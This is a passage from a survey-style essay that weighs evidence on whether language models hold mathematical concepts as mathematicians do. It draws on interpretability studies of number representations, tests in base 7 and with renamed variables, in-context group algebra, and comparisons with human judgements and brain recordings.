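Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ describe how far the activations move along them. Each pair of numbers is therefore a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs with a larger first number from the rest. The model compares the numbers in stages. Some neurons in layer 14 compare them only within a limited range, while others identify the range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that holds for all the pairs tested, which were two-digit numbers with different first digits. Twelve neurons perform most of this computation.

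The narrow rules in layer 14 become a general comparison in layer 15. Someone who examined only layer 14 could easily conclude that the model has just a collection of narrow rules. A finding of narrow rules is therefore inconclusive until researchers have checked what the rest of the network does with them.

Kumar and colleagues compared possible shapes directly, using sums and products of numbers from 0 to 99. One shape was clearly the best in 338 cases, and in all of them it was either a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon is their name for a helix whose radius changes with the number, and a torus is a ring-shaped surface that combines two circles. They see this as refining the helix account rather than contradicting it.

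They then measured how much the models' answers depend on the shapes. For each quantity, they took the part of the activations from which a probe could read it and replaced that part with an average value, which lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Replacing only the directions that the shape occupies lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. The shape therefore accounts for much of the effect, but the models also use information that it leaves out. The first kind of replacement lowered accuracy by only 5.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 15.4 in GPT-J and 18.1 in Pythia. Llama may store more copies of the same information, or do more of the computation at tokens other than the equals sign.

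### Circles from word counts

A sceptic can explain the circles without supposing that the models understand cycles or numbers. Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that such shapes come from regularities in text. For example, January may appear near February about as often as May appears near June, because how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

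A made-up example with the four seasons illustrates how this produces a circle. Suppose the table shows how often each pair of seasons occurs together.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A standard way to compress such a table is to find its eigenvectors, the patterns that multiplication by the table only rescales, and keep those with the largest scaling factors. The largest factor here is 9, for the pattern $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which doesn't distinguish the seasons. Next come $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, both with factor 3. Using these two as coordinates puts winter at $(1, 0)$, spring at $(0, 1)$, summer at $(-1, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -1)$, in order around a circle. Whenever the counts depend only on the distance around a cycle, the patterns can be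 written as sines and cosines. A program that only compresses word counts could therefore arrange the months in a circle without being able to work out which month follows August.

The same reasoning could explain why the waves for numbers fit base 10. People often round to multiples of 10 and 100, so numbers with the same last digit probably occur in similar contexts. If so, it would be unsurprising even if all models had exactly the same frequencies, because they learned from similar text. This possible explanation makes the shape of the activations weaker evidence that a model grasps the mathematical structure, and much of the evidence from probes and similarity measures is of this kind.

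Counts of which words occur together do not explain how a model adds. Suppose the training text contains every sum $a + b = c$ with $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 99, each equally often. The number 36 then appears as $a$ together with every $c$ from 36 to 135, once for each $b$. Counting pairs of numbers therefore reveals the range of possible sums, but learning that 36 and 59 make 95 rather than 94 requires all three numbers together. A model needs some procedure for combining two encoded numbers, and the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are evidence of one. They also found that the model adds on a different circle from the circle of months, whose shape word counts explain well.

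Researchers could test the two explanations by training two small models, one on ordinary text with correct sums and the other on the same text with answers swapped between sums of nearly the same size, so that 36 + 59 might be followed by 97. The swaps would hardly change the counts of pairs. If both models developed the same waves but only the first had neurons that combined them correctly, the waves would come from word counts and the ability to add would come from the correct sums. If the waves were also weaker in the second model, learning to add must have helped shape the encoding of numbers.

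### Other operations and properties

Most of this evidence concerns adding and comparing small numbers, a narrow part of what a mathematician knows about the integers. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (2025), Kvinge, Coda and colleagues examined a wider range of properties, using operations that combine two inputs into one result, such as addition and multiplication. They checked whether the models captured the geometry of the inputs, simple facts about the two numbers, and algebraic laws of the operation, rather than scoring the answers.

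The results were mixed. The models often stored much relevant information. For instance, when a model read $a \times b$, its activations contained information about what $a$ and $b$ are divisible by. This is useful for multiplying, though nobody had asked for it. Sometimes the activations also reproduced a known mathematical structure, such as a patch of the two-dimensional plane. But these representations tended to be local and not robust.

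That is an important difference from a mathematician's concept. Someone who knows why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can apply the rule to a number of any length in any setting. A model whose representation works for one range of numbers may give the same answers within that range but have nothing that carries over outside it. The mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B shows that some of what these models learn does carry over from ordinary sums to months and hours, but those tasks are all common in text and all involve small totals.

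## The same structure in unfamiliar notation

Llama 3.1 8B uses the same few neurons to add months and to add numbers, but its training text is full of both. A stricter test is to write a structure in symbols that a model has rarely seen used for it. If the model represents the structure abstractly, the change of symbols should make little difference.

### Arithmetic in base 7

In base 7, the digits run from 0 to 6 and each place is worth seven times the place to its right, so 66 means $6 \times 7 + 6 = 48$. The school method of addition still works, with a carry at 7 instead of 10. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used sums in unusual bases to test whether language models had learned the general method or only its base-10 version. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but researchers still use the idea. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example,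 pairs ordinary sums with sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from 2025 on arithmetic problems in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of one to ten digits and giving each model 32 attempts per problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base 7, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 8% of three-digit sums right on the first attempt, though it got 98% right at least once in 32. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest task. The models never solved 40% of these problems, averaged over models and lengths. One model with 7 billion parameters failed every attempt on 6% of the three-digit problems and 74% of the four-digit problems.

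The multiplication tables are different in base 7, where $5 \times 6$ is 42, so someone who knows only the ordinary tables has to work out every such product. The size of the numbers isn't the difficulty, because the largest four-digit number in base 7 is only 2,400 in ordinary notation. The results show that these models rely heavily on base 10, but so do most people who understand numbers well. The eight models are also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their scores are little evidence of what those can do.

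A correct answer in base 7 is ambiguous too, because these models write out their reasoning first. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints model responses that contain two methods for adding 66 and 50 in base 7. One is to add the digits directly. $6 + 0$ is 6, and $6 + 5$ is 11, or 14 in base 7, so the sum is 146. The other is to convert the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, add them to get 83, and convert that back to 146. A model could use the second method even if it could add only in base 10. It would still have to know that 66 in base 7 and 48 in base 10 are the same number, which is part of what a mathematician knows.

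### New names and new settings

Another way to disguise a problem is to change its details. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), the 2024 benchmark GSM-Symbolic did this by generating thousands of versions of school word problems with different numbers. But new numbers also change the calculation, so a wrong answer could be an arithmetic error. Renaming the variables is a cleaner test because it changes neither the mathematics nor the answer.

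Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried both kinds of change on 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students in the United States and Canada. One problem concerns a buoy whose volume is $V = \frac{5}{3}\pi r^2 h$. In four renamed versions, $r$ became "radius", the irrelevant word "monument", the misleading "perimeterlength", or the random string "qzxwvtnp", and the other variables were renamed in the same way. A fifth version kept the plan of the solution but changed the setting, so that the buoy had one cone instead of two.

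Renaming did little harm. Descriptive names like "radius" made no clear difference, and under the strongest kind of renaming the median accuracy loss among 18 models was 2.1 percentage points. The changed setting cost 10.3 points, and strong models suffered as well:

| Model | Original problems | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 38.6% |

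All three models are from 2025. Hao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Pavel Golikov and colleagues, who changed the text of problems from the school competition AIME in 13 ways and found the leading models largely resilient.

Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of current models is carrying a plan into a new setting. That may be right, but the changed problems may also be harder. In the original buoy problem, the best ratio of height to radius is $\frac{2}{5}\sqrt{5}$. In the changed version it is the positive root of

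$$15x^3 - 32x^2 + 96x - 128 = 0,$$

which is about 1.552. A person who knew exactly what to do would still be more likely to go wrong here. A model may also have seen some of the original problems in training, and it could recognise them behind new variable names but not as easily behind a new setting.

Hao and colleagues report a more alarming figure for renaming, with the median model failing 40% of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved. But total accuracy hardly fell, so the models must also have solved renamed problems whose originals they had missed. Much of the 40% is probably variation that would also appear if the models tried the same problems twice.

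A follow-up experiment with four models fits this reading. When a model had solved the original problem but failed the renamed one, the researchers gave it the opening of an expert's solution, and it then solved the renamed problem significantly more often than without help. The opening of the model's own earlier solution, with the names changed to match, did not help significantly. If the new names had led the model away from its earlier solution, the opening of that solution should have helped it return. The expert's opening may have helped just by making the problem easier.

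So good models treat variable names as placeholders, as mathematicians do. This is a weak form of notation-independence, since the rest of the problem stays familiar.

### Letters with no fixed meaning

The most thorough experiment of this kind removes all familiar meaning from the symbols. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of facts about finite groups, written in 16 letters. A sequence might begin "kk = t, wt = k, tt = r" and later ask for "kt =". The researchers randomly reassigned letters to group elements for every sequence, so k might stand for an element of a different group in the next one. The network could learn what k stood for only from the facts in the current sequence.

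The network that Todd and colleagues studied most closely has four layers. They trained it by ordinary next-token prediction on sequences of 200 facts from cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and dihedral groups with 6, 8 and 10, often with several groups in one sequence. By the end of a sequence, the network could answer about 90% of questions by copying an earlier fact. They therefore also tested it on questions where neither the fact nor the version with its two elements swapped had appeared, and its accuracy was still 99.4%. It did about as well on three groups of eight elements that it had not been trained on.

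To find out how the network did this, the researchers wrote sequences that each allowed a particular method. The table illustrates the methods with addition modulo 4, where r, k, t and w stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The accuracies are for sequences of 50 facts.

| Method | Facts in the sequence | Question and answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | kt = w | kt = w | 100% |
| Copying with the order swapped | tk = w | kt = w | 98% |
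| Recognising the identity | rw = w | rk = k | 99% |
| Elimination | kk = t, wt = k, tt = r | kt = w | 97% |
| Associativity | ww = t, kw = r, rw = w | kt = w | 60% |

Elimination works as in a sudoku, because every element appears exactly once in each row and each column of a group's table. Since kk is t, kt can't also be t. Since wt is k and tt is r, kt can't be k or r either, which leaves only w. In the bottom row, the network has to replace t with ww and move the brackets: $k(ww) = (kw)w = rw = w$.

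### How the network applies these rules

Todd and colleagues then used interventions to trace every method except associativity. Copying depends mainly on one attention head, a unit that moves information from some tokens to others. When they transferred this head's activations from a sequence that contained the answer to one that didn't, the probability of the copied letter rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also copies from swapped facts, a rule that holds only in commutative groups. It does this even in dihedral groups, where the order often matters, and there the letter it favoured most was right only 32.5% of the time.

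The network handles the identity in two steps. One part raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts have shown to be the identity. If r is the identity, this leaves k as the answer to "rk =". The researchers found a direction in the activations that controls the first step. When they pushed the activations along it on questions that did not involve the identity, the network answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact suggesting that the left-hand letter was the identity, the network gave the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

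For elimination, the network tracks which letters belong to the same group and which ones the facts rule out. Todd and colleagues located the record of group membership in 16 dimensions of the last attention layer. When they swapped that record between two sequences and left the ruled-out letters unchanged, the network gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. They found these dimensions by training a linear map to produce that effect, but the same procedure failed at most other places in the network, so the map alone doesn't explain the success.

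None of this resembles the circles that networks learn when each symbol always stands for the same element. The vector for k can't encode a position on a circle, because k has no position until the sequence begins. The network also has a rule for the identity, which Kvinge and colleagues couldn't find in networks trained on a single group. They point out that a person who knows which element is the identity can calculate with it while knowing almost nothing else about the group. Todd and colleagues' network learned to do this. The rule was also more useful in its task than in Kvinge and colleagues' task, because it settles about 29% of the questions that copying can't answer.

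The training data strongly influenced what the network learned. Networks trained on sequences that mixed more groups tended to do better on questions that could not be answered by copying, and learned to answer them sooner, though their training loss was higher. Copying gives the answer less often in such sequences. So gradient descent can produce circles or general rules about symbols, depending on which helps predict the text.

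### Rules that fall short of a group

A notation-independent representation would give an element the same internal state whichever letter stood for it. None of the mechanisms that Todd and colleagues identified does this. The network applies the same rules to any letters, but it doesn't seem to recognise a particular group when it is written in new letters.

The network's weakness with associativity matters because a table with the sudoku property, called a quasigroup, is a group only if it is also associative. On quasigroups, the network got at most half of the questions right when copying was impossible, but up to 100% of those that elimination could settle. It applied elimination correctly outside the groups it was trained on. On tables with no structure, it scored close to zero because the known entries give no information about the missing ones.

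The network needed about 200 facts to become nearly perfect on the dihedral group with ten elements. Someone who used associativity freely could work out the whole table of 100 facts from just 20, because two elements generate the group and the facts in their two rows determine the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network's facts were random and included repeats, but it suggests that the network reconstructs the table piece by piece rather than from a few generators. On the sequences designed to test associativity, its accuracy fell as facts were added, from 60% with 50 facts to 40% with 200.

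The experiment shows that next-token prediction can teach a transformer to reason with symbols whose meaning it has to infer. Large language models train on these symbols, such as $x$, which means something new in every problem, and also on symbols like 36, whose meaning is nearly fixed. They may therefore have a mechanism for each kind, but this experiment can't show that they do, because its networks were trained only on group facts.

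### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A concept can also take different forms in the same alphabet. A student might meet a group as a list of axioms or as a table to check against them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Their concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, so the evidence for mathematics is indirect.

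They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, with $f^*$ as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a small set of questions $S$ can be enough to detect every human misunderstanding. An exam uses such a set. A model has what they call potemkin understanding if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*.$$

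A model can pass a test that people could pass only by understanding a concept, yet still misunderstand the concept. For example, it might state the group axioms correctly and then accept the patchwork's table for addition modulo 6 as a group, even though the operation in that table isn't associative.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts, and the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they report failure rates of 0.55 for recognizing examples, 0.40 for producing one, and 0.40 for editing one. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

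*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the researchers doubled the error rates, so that a score of 1 means guessing rather than always being wrong. The post halves all three figures, but Mancoridis and colleagues state that they rescaled only the first. The models therefore misjudged about 28% of examples and failed the other two tasks about 40% of the time. More seriously, the post objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people, and that the study did not give the tasks to any people for comparison. The study therefore shows that these models often misapplied concepts they could define, but not that people would do so less often.

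Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then to judge in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. This test can distinguish a model with an unusual but stable concept from one with no stable concept. The paper reports double the rate at which models disagreed with themselves. The actual rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. Such a large difference between two models from roughly the same period suggests that inconsistency isn't a fixed property of language models.

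### What would count as independence from notation

Almost any change of notation creates difficulties that have nothing to do with mathematical structure. Unfamiliar symbols slow people down as well. A name like "qzxwvtnp" probably takes several tokens where $r$ takes one, so a model has to combine more pieces before it can start on the problem. The numeral 66 is difficult in base 7 because it is familiar, and a model has to override what it learned about treating it as sixty-six. Ni reports that when researchers translated school word problems into ten languages, the gap between English and the others was larger than on non-numerical tasks. Differences in how the languages write numbers could explain this, but here too a model might read the problem badly and still understand the mathematics.

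A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the structure. If accuracy doesn't change, that may only mean the model translated the problem back into familiar notation in its written work. Researchers can prevent this by requiring an immediate answer. The model might still translate the problem in its early layers, but that would count as notation-independence. Researchers can only tell whether this happens by examining the activations.

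Ni similarly requires any model that understands numbers to represent 0.5, $\frac{1}{2}$, $5 \times 10^{-1}$ and 50% internally in a way that preserves their equality. The separate but parallel patterns that Hu and colleagues found for digits and number words don't quite meet this standard. Hao and colleagues also cite *Fragile Reasoning*, a 2026 study in which Shoukang Han and colleagues altered school word problems without changing their meaning and probed the activations to find where the failures arose. That approach could help separate errors in reading the problems from errors in the mathematics.

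In a model that answers base-7 sums immediately, a researcher could copy the internal state for the base-7 numeral 66 into the ordinary sum "30 + 10 =", replacing the state for 30. If the model then answered 58, the copied state would represent the number 48 in a form that ordinary addition can use. An answer of 76 would mean that the state still represented the digits, and an answer of 40 would mean that the swap had no effect. The evidence would be stronger if the result held for many numbers and also when copying from base 10 to base 7.

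The researcher could also switch off the neurons that perform ordinary addition, like the 28 found in Llama, and test whether the model could still count and add in base 7. If it could count but not add, both notations would depend on the same addition mechanism. If its base-7 sums were unaffected, the model would have a separate procedure for them, however accurate its answers were.

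## Comparisons with human judgements, errors and brain recordings

A model could represent numbers the same way in every notation and still organise them quite differently from the way people do. To test this, researchers give people and models the same task and compare their answers, errors or internal activity. Most of the people in these studies are students or members of the public, not mathematicians.

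### The number game

In the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, a player sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to an unstated set and guesses which others belong. After seeing 2 and 8, a player who accepts 64 is probably thinking of powers of 2, while one who accepts 7 is probably thinking of numbers close to the examples.

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the game to OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. They used 255 sets of one to four examples and asked about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each. They compared the model's answers with human answers from an existing dataset, which had at least nine people per question. They don't report these people's mathematical training, so the human baseline is best treated as the general public.

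Their yardstick was a Bayesian model with a long list of candidate sets. Some follow rules, such as the primes or the multiples of 5, and the others are intervals, such as 20 to 30. A number $\lambda$ fixes the share of the prior probability that goes to rules. After $n$ examples $X$ that all belong to a set $h$ with $|h|$ members,

$$P(h \mid X) \propto \frac{P(h)}{|h|^n},$$

so small sets gain on large ones. There are six powers of 2 from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so the examples 2 and 8 favour the powers of 2 by a factor of $50^2/6^2 \approx 69$. The interval from 2 to 8 has seven members and does almost as well as the powers of 2, so the choice between those two depends largely on the prior. To predict whether a new number belongs, the Bayesian model adds up the probabilities of all the sets that contain it.

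The best-fitting value of $\lambda$ was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, and a value of 1 gives intervals no weight. Even with that value, the Bayesian model described o1-mini poorly. The table shows how far several versions were from the actual answers, on a scale where 0 means identical.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and intervals weighted equally | 0.36 | 0.56 |
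| Best-fitting weights | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the size of sets | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable set | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the prior and uses the set with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The bottom row fits o1-mini best, mainly because of how o1-mini responds to a single example. If the example is 10, the set with the highest likelihood contains only 10, and o1-mini accepted almost nothing else. People also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

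o1-mini differed from people most when it had the least information. It may lack people's sense of which numbers are similar, or it may have interpreted the question more strictly, as asking which numbers certainly belong. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B gave less systematic answers than o1-mini. Mathematicians may also rely on rules more than the public does. If so, a strong preference for rules would make a model less like the average person and more like a mathematician.

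### Sorting problems by method

Mathematicians differ from beginners in which problems they consider alike. In 1982 Alan Schoenfeld and Douglas Herrmann asked mathematics professors and undergraduates to group problems that could be solved in similar ways. The professors mostly grouped them by the underlying principle, while the students relied more on surface features, such as the objects a problem mentioned. After an intensive course in problem solving, the students' groupings became more like the professors'.

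Michelene Chi and colleagues had found the same contrast in physics a year earlier. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) reports that eight introductory students put inclined-plane problems in one group and pulley problems in another, whereas graduate students sorted by physical principle. But a quarter of the experts also had a category for springs, and more advanced novices mixed the two approaches. According to *Contributions from cognitive research to mathematics and science education* (2007), researchers have interpreted such results as evidence that experts' knowledge is organised in a way that novices' knowledge is not.

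No published study seems to have repeated the sorting task with language models and mathematics problems. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) reports a small test in physics, in which GPT-5 Thinking sorted 60 exam questions by similarity of solution. Its groups fell between the two human patterns, because it organised the questions by topic but in a way relevant to their solutions.

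Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether a model can tell when two solutions to a maths problem use the same method. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of correct solutions, two people per pair, and agreed on 64 of them. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 62 of those 64. The researchers settled the other 16 themselves. They report 85% agreement overall, which implies that GPT-5.2 matched them on only six of the 16. GPT-5.2 therefore recognises clear differences of method much as educated people do. But the people used a definition of "different approaches", so the result doesn't show that a model would group solutions by method if left to choose.

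Lee and colleagues also measured similarity with embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes to summarise a text. A reworded solution was often further from the original than a solution that used a different method. A researcher who compared embeddings could therefore conclude that a model sorts like a novice, while one who asked a model directly could conclude that it sorts more like an expert.

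Fine-tuning can also indicate which problems a model treats as alike. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, used a language model to generate problems in probability and combinatorics, each suited to one of two methods. One method is to find an invariant, a quantity that no permitted step changes. The other, double counting, is to count the same collection in two ways and equate the results. The researchers fine-tuned five small open models on worked solutions from one combination of topic and method and tested them on another.

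On average, practice with the same method in the other topic raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points more than practice with the other method in the same topic. In a second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two new methods, the advantage was 14.3 points. Method mattered more than topic in all 40 model-target comparisons, although problems on the same topic had more similar wording and embeddings.

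We would expect this result if the models sorted problems the way experts do. But the similarity measures compared the problem statements, while the models trained on the solutions. Solutions that use the same method may share phrases and layout even when the problems look different, so the models could have learned a template for writing solutions. No people took part, so we don't know whether students would benefit in the same way.

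### Which problems are interesting

Mathematicians also judge which problems are worth solving. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared 12 language models' ratings of how interesting problems are with ratings they collected from 63 online participants who had taken college mathematics and 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

For the online group's 18 problems, each model's average ratings explained 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings, so some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The problems ranged from $28 + 13$ to competition questions, which makes broad agreement fairly easy.

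People and models seem to differ more in the reasons for their ratings. An average participant's ratings of difficulty explained 47% of the variation in their ratings of interest, compared with 90% or more for the reasoning models. These models apparently treat "interesting" as nearly the same as "hard". Models that are better at mathematics do not necessarily resemble people more closely. Mistral 7B Instruct best reproduced the spread of human opinion, while GPT-5, which is far stronger at mathematics, was one of the worst on this measure.

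### Brain recordings

In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields. The participants heard statements and judged each one true, false or meaningless. In the mathematicians, statements about algebra, analysis, topology and geometry all activated a similar network of parietal, inferior temporal and prefrontal regions. This network overlapped with areas that respond to simple numbers and lay largely outside the classical language areas.

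Later work suggests a less clear separation. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which arithmetical principles activated parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes more than calculation did. *Math on cortex* reports that researchers still disagree about how much the brain's network for meaning is involved in advanced mathematics. The answer may depend on how long and complex the task is, and on whether the scan covers hearing a statement or thinking about it afterwards.

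The scans show where a mathematician's brain is active but not how it represents a structure such as a group, so they don't establish that a system trained on language lacks whatever mathematicians use. A language model can also develop specialised parts for mathematics, such as the 28 neurons that do most of Llama's addition.

In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues compared models directly with brain activity. They recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from 25 adults in a university's participant pool who completed sequences of icons. Each sequence followed one of eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA. Eight open models completed the same sequences written as words.

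People were right 82% of the time. The three models with about 70 billion parameters scored between 75% and 82%, and the other five scored below 40%. The researchers correlated each model's accuracy on the eight patterns with people's. The correlation was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-72B but only 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B, the most accurate of the eight models. With only eight patterns, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Three proprietary models scored 99% or more, so they made too few errors for their accuracy across the patterns to resemble people's.

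The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare activations with EEG. For each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight patterns, they measured how much a model's activations differed between the two patterns, and how much people's EEG differed as they looked at the icons. They correlated the 28 differences in the model with the 28 in people. For each model, they used the layer that best separated the patterns.

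The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25, and none was statistically significant. In their abstract, Pinier and colleagues call them "moderate" without mentioning that they weren't significant. They argue that the result may still be genuine because all eight correlations were positive and clearly higher than those with EEG recorded between trials. But all eight models were compared with the same human data, and the models' activations resembled one another, so this is much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. The researchers also say that the study had little statistical power with 25 participants.

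### Why similar patterns need not mean a shared concept

Even a high correlation would not have shown that the models and the people shared a concept. For example, each number $n$ is at distance $n$ from the start of a ruler, but at distance $\log n$ from the start of a slide rule. For the numbers 1 to 5, the distances between pairs on the two instruments have a correlation of 0.88, so a similarity analysis would rate them as closely matched. Yet laying the lengths for 2 and 3 end to end gives 5 on the ruler, which adds the numbers, and 6 on the slide rule, which multiplies them. The analysis misses this difference because it compares only the distances, not what the system does with them.

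Two networks can also use the same algorithm but have different distances between numbers. Suppose both add modulo 7 by the clock algorithm, one with a circle at frequency 1 and the other with a circle at frequency 2. They rotate and combine positions in exactly the same way, but they place different numbers next to each other. The distances between numbers in one network have a correlation of −0.5 with those in the other.

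Correlations can also come from something many systems have in common. Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, tested which four-sided shapes were hardest for image models in an odd-one-out task. The errors of one model, CLIP, correlated significantly with people's errors and, less strongly, with baboons'. In the original experiments, people did better with regular shapes like squares, but baboons did not. The correlation with people's errors was therefore not enough to show that CLIP shared their sense of regularity. The paper has better evidence for this, because CLIP also did better with regular shapes.

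Researchers often infer shared concepts when a model's similarities match people's, but a match doesn't show that the model uses its concepts as people do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the similarities between Llama 3 70B's representations of words had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings. FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, did much worse at 0.46, but it reached that figure without being able to reason about anything. The study also concerns mostly everyday objects rather than mathematics. The same caution applies to models' similarity ratings of numbers, which can follow shared digits even in a model that rarely confuses digits with amounts.

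### Inferring that the rules have changed

A more demanding comparison tests whether a representation supports the same generalisation in people and in models. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task in which the player learns whether to answer left or right for each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". At intervals, all four correct answers switch sides without warning. A player who understands this can change all four answers after one error, while a player who has learned four separate facts has to relearn each one.

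The human baseline was 41 people recruited online. In sessions that showed this kind of inference, people answered more than 90% of trials correctly straight after their first error, and models answered about 80% correctly. Open Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters showed this kind of inference in only 16% of sessions.

People showed this inference much more often than the models, but the comparison is biased in people's favour. Zeng and Wang excluded the 17 people who scored below 80% overall. Someone who relearned every word separately would make four errors in a typical block of about 23 trials and score at most about 83%, so the cutoff probably removed many of those who did not infer the switch. The models only had to show that they had learned the answers by the end of a block.

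Zeng and Wang then trained a linear classifier to tell from a model's activations which set of answers applied, using two of the words for training and the other two for testing. It was right 75% of the time in sessions without inference and 85% in sessions with it, and it did best in the later layers. So when the models inferred the switch, their representation of it carried over from one word to another.

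They recorded no brain activity themselves but compared this result with a 2024 study by Hristos Courellis and colleagues, who found a similar arrangement in neurons of the human hippocampus when people made such inferences. The match is partial, because the models had a strong signal for the current rules before the next word appeared, even in sessions without inference, whereas in people the signal was more specific to sessions with inference. The resemblance may also be a result of the task, since any system that changes all four answers after one error needs some signal that applies to all four words.

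An intervention gives better evidence that the signal affects the models' behaviour. When the researchers trained the models to represent the switch in a more parallel way across conditions, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. However, this training used labels for which rules were in force, and some of the improvement may have come from those labels.

### Chess concepts in early and late layers

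*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) seems to show human concepts fading as a network processes a chess position. The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level, but it is not a language model. The researchers trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's territory). They used expert labels on the positions as the human baseline.

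The probes reached accuracies of up to 85% in layers 2 and 5 of the network's 18, but typically 50% to 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network starts with human concepts and drifts towards "alien representations" as it computes its move.

The high scores in early layers may not be evidence that the network represents human concepts. The network received each position together with a move, and the main probes read the activations at the token used to evaluate that move. One of the six concepts is the advance of the a, b or c pawns, and a probe could detect many examples of it by recognising a pawn move. The researchers report no control tasks with random labels and no test on an untrained network, either of which could have shown how much the probes learned from the input alone.

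The low scores in later layers are just as hard to interpret. One of the three types of probe took the activations at every token as input. In principle it could have matched the simpler probes by ignoring the other tokens, but it reached at most 67% on standard chess, where the best probe reached 86%, so it must have missed information that was there. The other probes may also have missed information in the later layers, especially since each had about a thousand weights and there were at most 1,500 standard positions. A network may also use a concept early on and keep only its effect on the value of the move.

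Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. They take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns, but the probes had been trained only on standard chess and may themselves have failed to generalise.

An intervention would be more informative. If researchers removed the signal for a knight outpost from an early layer and the network then stopped choosing moves that depend on one, the network would be using something like the human concept, even if no probe could find it in layer 15.

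## What machine-produced proofs show about the concepts behind them

When a person writes a long and original proof, we normally conclude that she understands the ideas in it. For a language model's proof, we have to ask separately whether it is correct, whether it uses concepts mathematicians recognise, and whether the model's internal representations resemble those concepts. Mathematicians can determine whether the proof is correct without answering the other two questions.

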